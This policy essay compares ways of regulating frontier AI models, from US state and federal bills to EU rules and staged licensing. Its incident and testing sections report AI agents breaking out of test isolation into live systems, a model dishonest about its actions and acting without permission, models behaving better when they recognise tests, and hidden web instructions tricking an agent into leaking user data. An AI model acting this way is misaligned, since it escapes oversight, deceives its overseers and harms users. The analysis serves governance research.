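| American AI Security Act | Bill | Developer and National Security Agency | The agency, through its recommendations | Developer may release after the deadline | New review |
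| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Developer and registered evaluators | Developer, unless a judge halts the model | Developer may release | New report for each new model |

### Laws that leave the judgement to the developer

SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. If such a developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

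SB 53 lists the subjects that a developer's framework must cover, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities, but lets the developer set the limits it has to meet. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, and a new model scores 66. The developer can add the safeguards, or it can raise the limit to 70 and publish its reasons within 30 days. A carmaker whose crash dummy records a head injury score of 720 can't raise NHTSA's limit of 700. Still, California can penalize a developer that breaks its published framework, so SB 53 is stronger than a voluntary promise.

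New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given New York its own safety standard to enforce. The final version dropped that ban.

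The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits, which start later than the law's other requirements. An auditor can catch a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but a developer can easily pass the audit if its framework requires little.

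The Trump administration has tried to discourage more states from passing such laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

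The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties after release by demanding information, imposing fines, and ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

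Independent experts drafted a code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet these duties, and European standards bodies are expected to write formal standards later. The code tells developers to set their own risk thresholds, so European law also leaves them considerable freedom, although outsiders have written more of the procedure.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, are closer to the American system for cars. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own product against the law and signs a declaration of conformity, a procedure called internal control. It can rely on European standards once they are published. Some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features need an outside assessor if the provider has not applied such standards. NHTSA considered a similar arrangement for automated cars in 2016.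 The Act's high-risk rules have yet to take effect, and they would apply to a frontier model only when someone builds it into a high-risk product.

### Independent verification under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would add private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. A developer's duties depend on its size:

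| Tier | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; yearly outside audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; registration |
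| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." But the tiers leave a gap, because each of the upper two requires revenue as well as spending. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would be neither large nor very large. It would have to report incidents, but it would need no framework, auditor or verifier, even if it used the model heavily inside the company.

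The Commerce Department could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill would not cover the model until Congress changed the law.

Large developers would also have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. Registration is a weak barrier because a developer only has to identify its owners and contacts and pay a fee, and nobody evaluates the model.

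The central requirement for the very large developers is that each would choose and hire a licensed independent verification organization and give it access to records, staff and systems. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan of its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would grant the license if the plan was adequate and the organization was independent of the industry.

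The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to report that within seven days.

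A developer could still release a model that its verifier considered unsafe. The bill sets no direct penalty for refusing a recommended fix, though it allows for regulations that would make some fixes compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails. The result depends heavily on a probability that the developer and verifier would have to estimate with little experience. The FDA also weighs benefits against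 risks, but mainly for the patients who take the drug. An AI catastrophe could harm people who never used the model.

Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science advances, and that the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work failed. The threat of losing a licence would matter a great deal, because the bill would let people sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier could keep its licence after a developer's precautions failed if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This would give it good reason to report problems, but it would also depend on developers for business.

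The bill would also require a developer to publish a new report by the time it released a "substantial modification" to an already released model. Adding a feature, opening the model to new fine-tuning or publishing its weights would count if the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A tool that let the model run programs would probably qualify. As with reactor changes under section 50.59, the developer would first judge whether a change qualified, using criteria written by the government.

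### Emergency orders in the same bill

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training and internal use as well as release, and would usually apply to modified versions of the model. The bill defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from a single incident. Deaths spread across separate crashes, like the 124 linked to General Motors' ignition switch, would not count.

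The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without waiting to complete a technical assessment. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at that hearing.

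A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If the government did nothing, the developer could resume using the model. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. A court could not review an order until it became final, except on constitutional grounds.

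### The rewrite and the dispute over state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state laws, and courts might have to decide whether the word "new" exempts existing laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year limit on state laws in the bill's forerunner, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sets no end date for its restriction.

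Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, thinks even a three-year restriction is too long for such a fast-moving technology, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the same panel event, Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

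On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not endorsed the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

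The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. Maloy, the Republican among the three, said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which could mean either publishing a report or winning approval.

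Bills that have not passed will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hopes House Republicans can pass an AI bill over the summer, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the two parties could agree on some AI legislation in the next Congress, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican is still president.

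### Two bills with a gate before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join it and hand over code, training data, weights or other information on request. The bill would ban anyone from releasing such a system without complying, and it expressly counts publishing open weights as a release. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

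Joining the programme would be enough to allow release, whatever the tests found. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block release. A developer could learn that its model readily helped testers attack a power grid and still release it lawfully. The government would know about the danger and might then use some other power. The scheme is much weaker than drug approval, where the test results determine whether the company may sell.

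The bill's main purpose is to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days after the bill becomes law, the department would have to recommend such a system to Congress, including possible certification and licensing requirements. None of the bills discussed here would require separate permissions to train a model, use it internally and release it, so this work toward a permanent system is the closest any of them comes to the staged licensing of reactors.

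The American AI Security Act would give officials more say over the release of AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after a substantial modification. They would also supply information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

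The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

This default resembles the 1938 drug rule, under which an application took effect unless officials acted in time. But a drug reviewer could object just because a study was missing, while the NSA would have to find the dangers and propose remedies within 60 days. The effect would depend largely on whether the 60 days could start before the developer had handed over everything the agency needed.

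Suppose five developers each submit 12 new or modified models a year and every review takes the full 60 days. The NSA would have about ten reviews under way at any time. If it had enough specialists for only six at a time, it could finish about 37 of the 60 reviews each year, and developers could release the other 23 models unreviewed. A developer in a hurry would gain from a shortage of reviewers, as drug companies did before 1962.

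Gottheimer argues that the government must carry out these reviews because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. His argument is stronger for weapons than for other risks, because knowing what to test for in weapons may require secret information. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers for both.

### Powers to stop a model after release

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that would leave release decisions to developers and let the government go to court if a model proved dangerous. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* carries a Reuters account of the draft, which Politico first reported on 16 October 2026. Developers would test their models and publish the findings, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine them periodically. Developers could pay these evaluators as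 long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains who would be covered under Anthropic's June framework, on which its draft bill builds. The rules would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with no sales would therefore still be covered if it spent enough on research, whereas having no sales could keep it out of the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act.

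The Commerce Department could seek to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington.

If officials learned that a model was helping someone plan a biological attack, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop it the same day and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available until a judge acted. Judges can act quickly in an emergency, and requiring their agreement would make it harder for a government to shut down a company it disliked. But officials might have to prove that a disaster was imminent before anything had happened. Baker Botts notes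 that none of the AI incidents disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would override some state laws. In June Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law," so its critics and supporters may disagree about whether its own bill is strong enough to justify limiting that authority.

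Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are discussing a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a developer could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

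A duty of care is a broad standard, more like the rule for deciding whether a car is defective than the numerical limits in a crash test. Officials could apply it to a danger nobody had thought to test for, but developers would be less certain what it required. A power to block release would help only if officials learned about the danger in time. Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts on testing, while Cruz has emphasized biological and nuclear threats.

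### Voluntary access and the June shutdown

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and developers that decline to take part can still release their models.

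Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power: an export-control directive that barred non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Access did not resume until 30 June. Export law can require a licence before a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's citizenship may have to suspend access for everyone. CNA describes the episode as a forced suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models.

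For those 18 days, the default resembled the one for an unapproved drug, because a delay by officials did not allow Anthropic to restore access. In that limited sense, the directive worked as a gate. But it came after people had begun using the models, so it could not prevent any harm already done. It was also aimed at foreign users, and its terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. Export law sets no general safety test for AI models, so a developer could not know in advance what evidence would keep its product available.

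The directive also depended on Anthropic's control of its own servers, and would have been of little use against published weights.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to repeat this. Anthropic's draft would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would need a judge's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the executive branch could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. Officials could probably still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

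## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions each regime depends on

Premarket approval, self-certification and staged licensing each depend on certain facts about the product. For example, a check at the point of sale does little to prevent harm that happens earlier, and a recall can't work if the maker has no way to reach the product. Several incidents in 2026 bear on whether frontier AI models meet these conditions.

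### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training while it strengthened its controls. Anthropic later said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

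OpenAI also found problems when a few employees used a model trained for very long tasks in ordinary work. According to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access.

In September an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz. In internal tests, that model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

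Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Catastrophic Liability* that the risks of AI emerge during development, since a model could escape control or be stolen before anyone adopts it. Most of the 2026 incidents are public because the companies disclosed them, so there may be others.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make approval workable for drugs. They wrote in 2024, and later evidence helps to show how far frontier AI meets each one:

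| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A particular molecule | Weights, tools and settings can all change separately |
| Identifiable firms | Each application has a sponsor | A few leading developers, but many customers who modify models |
| Tests that measure risk | Known harms and large samples | Tests reveal some dangers but can't rule out others |
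| Visible testing | Registered trials | Mostly the developer's own records |
| Visible development | Unlisted drugs are hard to sell | Large training runs need large data centres, but smaller ones are easier to hide |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, hospitals and insurers | Few equivalents |

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles: officials would struggle to enforce testing rules and limits on development, and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but AI developers face no comparable workforce. The lack of supporting institutions makes this worse. A doctor who prescribes a drug can lose their professional licence, but a business that connects an AI model to its payment system usually has no such licence to lose.

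Carpenter and Ezell point out that lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, also need clear definitions, informative tests and ways to catch firms that don't comply. They draw on work by Neel Guha and colleagues, who examined in 2023 whether governments could feasibly require disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI.

Carpenter and Ezell don't consider the obstacles permanent, because drug approval took most of a century to develop alongside pharmacology and statistics. Governments could likewise begin with reporting rules and learn from the results. This is reasonable if early failures are small enough to learn from, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might create a situation that is hard to escape.

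### The argument for approval before release

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an FDA-like agency for algorithms in 2016. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons from the FDA for general-purpose AI in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute. On Carpenter and Ezell's reading, they offer a reason not to wait for lighter rules to fail, which is that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict regulation from the start. The argument for a gate at sale needs four premises:

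1. The regulator can identify a fixed product to approve.
2. Tests before sale predict harm after it.
3. The danger begins at sale.
4. The regulator can decide before the product is obsolete.

If all four are true, the gate keeps harmful models off the market and costs good ones only a tolerable delay.

Unlike a drug tablet, a frontier model is not a fixed product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what counts as a new model when a developer can retrain an old one slightly, combine several or surround them with new software. A strict definition would require paperwork for trivial changes, while a loose one would miss important changes. They also point to OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which performs better on many tasks when given more computing time per question. A regulator that tested such a model with a minute per question might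 learn little about what it could do with an hour.

The regulator could limit its approval to particular tools, uses and amounts of computing time, which could work for a model run on the developer's own servers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer, so nobody would have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. In their example, the rules cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The company would report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any of its models, and on major decisions between those reports. The rules could also cover dangers that a review of one model would miss, such as a spy on the staff, or a capable agent working with a weaker model that knows more about biological weapons.

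They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, because a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. They consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts already have ways to treat related companies as one. They admit they have no very good answer to the second, which is that small firms might build dangerous models well behind the frontier.

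Regulating the developer is a good way to decide who must report, but under an approval regime, an official who wants to stop a release must still specify what the company may not release. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the rules should let officials stop releases.

The premise about tests is the weakest. Carpenter and Ezell compare efforts to provoke bad behaviour from AI models to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Both test for the disasters people have thought of. The available tests can also be too easy. METR, a research group, measures AI abilities by how long a skilled person would need for the same task. In May 2026 it said that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator using those tasks would have trouble distinguishing a model that could do two days' work from one that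 could do two weeks' work.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that training might encourage this. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test tasks and sees no dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate of such behaviour is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognizes 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 300 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 1 in 100. The limit is about 3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)], where *n* is the number of tests and *q* is the share the model recognizes. As *q* approaches 1, a clean result provides almost no evidence of safety, and the developer may not know *q*.

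Imperfect tests can still be useful, and OpenAI's internal tests gave it good reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But passing a test is a much weaker reason to release a model than failing one is to withhold it. A regulator that applied the FDA's burden of proof strictly might therefore refuse every frontier model, while one that relaxed it would knowingly approve models on weak evidence.

The incidents of 2026 contradict the premise that danger begins at sale. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, as Carpenter and Ezell note, but someone can steal an abandoned model's weights and run them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, its most dangerous level, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated by California and the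 EU, applies its risk process to models used outside the company and only in some cases to models used internally.

Defenders of approval can answer that the FDA acts before sale too, since it can block a drug's first human trial. Requiring approval before release could also still prevent a lot of harm, because release greatly increases the number of users and gives malicious ones access. But if approval were required only for sale, the developer could keep using the model internally during a six-month review, perhaps to build its successor, while outsiders had no access.

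The pace of AI development is a further difficulty for premarket approval. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI had decided against releasing the next version. If a regulator worked to the FDA's standard ten-month target, a developer could train several more models before receiving a decision on the first. The FDA's newest programme aims to decide in one or two months, which would be more practical, but that review begins only after years of trials.

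If every developer faces the same review, none falls behind its competitors because of the delay, though users still wait for better models. But foreign developers might not face it. Carpenter and Ezell note that strict American drug rules did not start a race to the bottom, and that Europe moved towards them instead. AI may turn out differently, because a user can download a foreign model's weights in an afternoon.

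The regulator would also have to keep its tests up to date. Under the usual procedure for a significant federal rule, the White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). That can add up to seven or eight months, plus the time to draft the rule and answer comments. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should.

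### Courts and political abuse

A power to refuse releases would probably face a court challenge. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models or their output. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but is unlikely to protect model weights, because weights are instructions to a machine.

If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing scheme for releases would be an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a scheme normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. In drug approval the applicant carries the burden, so a law copied closely from the FDA's could fail in court even if the FDA's own law is secure.

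Courts don't require these safeguards for rules that apply regardless of what people say. Mark and Scher think testing whether a model seeks power or deceives its users might qualify as such a rule. Testing whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon is more likely to count as regulating content, which the government would have to justify under the strictest standard. Mark and Scher still expect a carefully written law to survive, partly because courts have accepted limits on speech to prevent terrorism even without proof that an attack was imminent. But they argue that Congress would have to grant the power clearly, since courts no longer let agencies infer such large powers from older statutes.

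The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that officials with this power would punish companies they disliked and favour those they knew. Its main evidence is the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic's models, which the government justified with verbal evidence and lifted after private talks. Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

One episode doesn't show that the government was retaliating, and officials may have had a real safety concern. But nobody outside the talks could check whether they did, which is a serious fault in itself. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval but accepts that a formal process would at least require technical grounds, published reasons and a chance to appeal. Its evidence is therefore stronger against unwritten discretion than against a statute with published tests.

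### The argument for self-certification

Letting developers certify their own models would avoid much of the delay and some of the political risk. The argument depends on these premises:

1. Standards are objective enough for the maker and the regulator to get the same result.
2. People notice failures and can trace them to the product.
3. Society can tolerate the first failures.
4. A recall repairs or removes the product.

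Objective standards for frontier models are scarce, and a recent OpenAI proposal shows how hard they are to write. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set threshold of ability. These thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the model's average error per token, so a lower figure means better prediction.

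Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000. One company's software divides the passage into 500 tokens and the other's into 625. The average errors per token are 2 and 1.6, so the perplexities are about 7.4 and 5.0, and a limit of 6 would treat equally good models differently. Regulators could correct for this by measuring error per character, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Even a perfect measure of ability would show only when a model needed safeguards, not whether they were good enough.

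Objective standards are easier to write for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. An inspector can check whether a computer cluster can reach the internet, much as a laboratory can check a crash dummy's readings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's post. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help, but the standards have not yet been written.

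AI failures can be much harder to notice than car crashes. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of hidden instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing its user's private information. The user may never find out. The agent's own account is not reliable evidence, as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its actions shows.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep independent records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its strongest models during training and testing. Software examines the model's internal activity as the model produces each token, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used for the work it covers. A regulator could require such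 records, but they would not exist for a model that people run on their own machines.

The incidents so far have been small enough to learn from. OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, much as a carmaker redesigns a part after the first few failures. But small failures won't necessarily come first. Carpenter and Ezell cite the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Society can tolerate a first failure if a model writes faulty accounting software, but not if it helps someone release a deadly virus.

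A recall works only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI withdrew its long-task model from employees and brought it back with changes, but nobody can withdraw published weights. Supporters of open weights can reasonably answer that many published models aren't dangerous enough to need a recall. But that has to stay true of the models people publish, so a developer would need much stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before selling access to the model.

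Self-certification therefore suits measurable faults in models that their developers still control. Its conditions are furthest from being met for the rare disasters that worry legislators most.

### The argument for staged licensing

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes gates during development, modelled mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning a run above some large amount of computing would need authorization to begin training. While officials monitored the run, they would write the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After passing, the model would receive a card stating where and how the developer could deploy it. Salvador believes these steps fit the way companies already build models. The argument for any such scheme has three premises:

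1. The projects are few and visible.
2. Officials can identify the stage at which danger begins.
3. Officials can judge a plan before the firm carries it out.

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, fewer than the companies that run nuclear reactors. The developers' largest training runs use so much equipment and electricity that data centre owners can detect them. Deciding which runs need a licence is harder than counting the firms. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the common legal threshold. They also ask whether the total should include failed runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

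OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. A model's abilities are a more direct measure of danger than the number of operations used to train it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer might avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. Requiring every large developer to run the same tests would reduce this incentive, but would not cover a small firm that had found a much cheaper training method.

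A nuclear reactor becomes much more dangerous when its fuel is loaded, but AI development has no single equivalent step. A model can do damage as soon as it can run programs on a connected computer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its abilities are hardest to establish during training.

Giving a model access to tools and networks is the closest equivalent to loading fuel into a reactor. A model can do far less without them, so officials could require approval before each major increase in access. OpenAI now works roughly this way, relying most on isolation during training and more on the model's own behaviour later. But isolation can fail, as it did in July and September. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on isolation alone, and now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Approval based on access would therefore need several safeguards behind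 it, just as a reactor has others besides its containment building.

The premise that a model can be judged from its plans is the hardest to defend. Engineers can calculate how a proposed reactor would respond to a broken pipe, but nobody can yet calculate whether a proposed model will deceive people. The authorization Salvador proposes would depend partly on the developer's estimate of how the model's abilities would grow. That estimate might be badly wrong because, as he notes, some abilities have appeared suddenly.

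Developers can still collect some evidence in advance. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. In September it set out how a developer could make a safety case for training a frontier model, so that a run would continue only if the evidence supported it. Mowshowitz was unsure that this would be enough but thought it far better than existing practice.

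*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases normally concern deployment. A safety case for training has to make a different kind of claim, because the finished system doesn't exist yet. The developer might argue that even a badly behaved model couldn't escape containment, which engineers can partly test, or that the model will probably behave well, which they can't test directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly issues construction permits before every safety question about the finished reactor is settled, but a half-built reactor can't act on its own while engineers work on those questions.

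### One model at three gates

Suppose a developer plans a large training run, then use of the model by 200 employees, then sale of access through its own servers. OpenAI already requires an internal safety review before a model is deployed internally and again before it is released. A law could let a regulator decide whether each of those steps may go ahead, and also whether the training run may begin.

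| Gate | Evidence available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training run | Plans, smaller models, forecasts of M's abilities, attempts to break through the security | How M itself will behave |
| Before internal deployment | Records from training, tests of M's abilities, outside testers' attempts to make it misbehave | How M acts over long tasks with real access |
| Before release | Records of internal use, repairs after failures, tests of filters and other safeguards | What millions of users, some of them malicious, will do with it |

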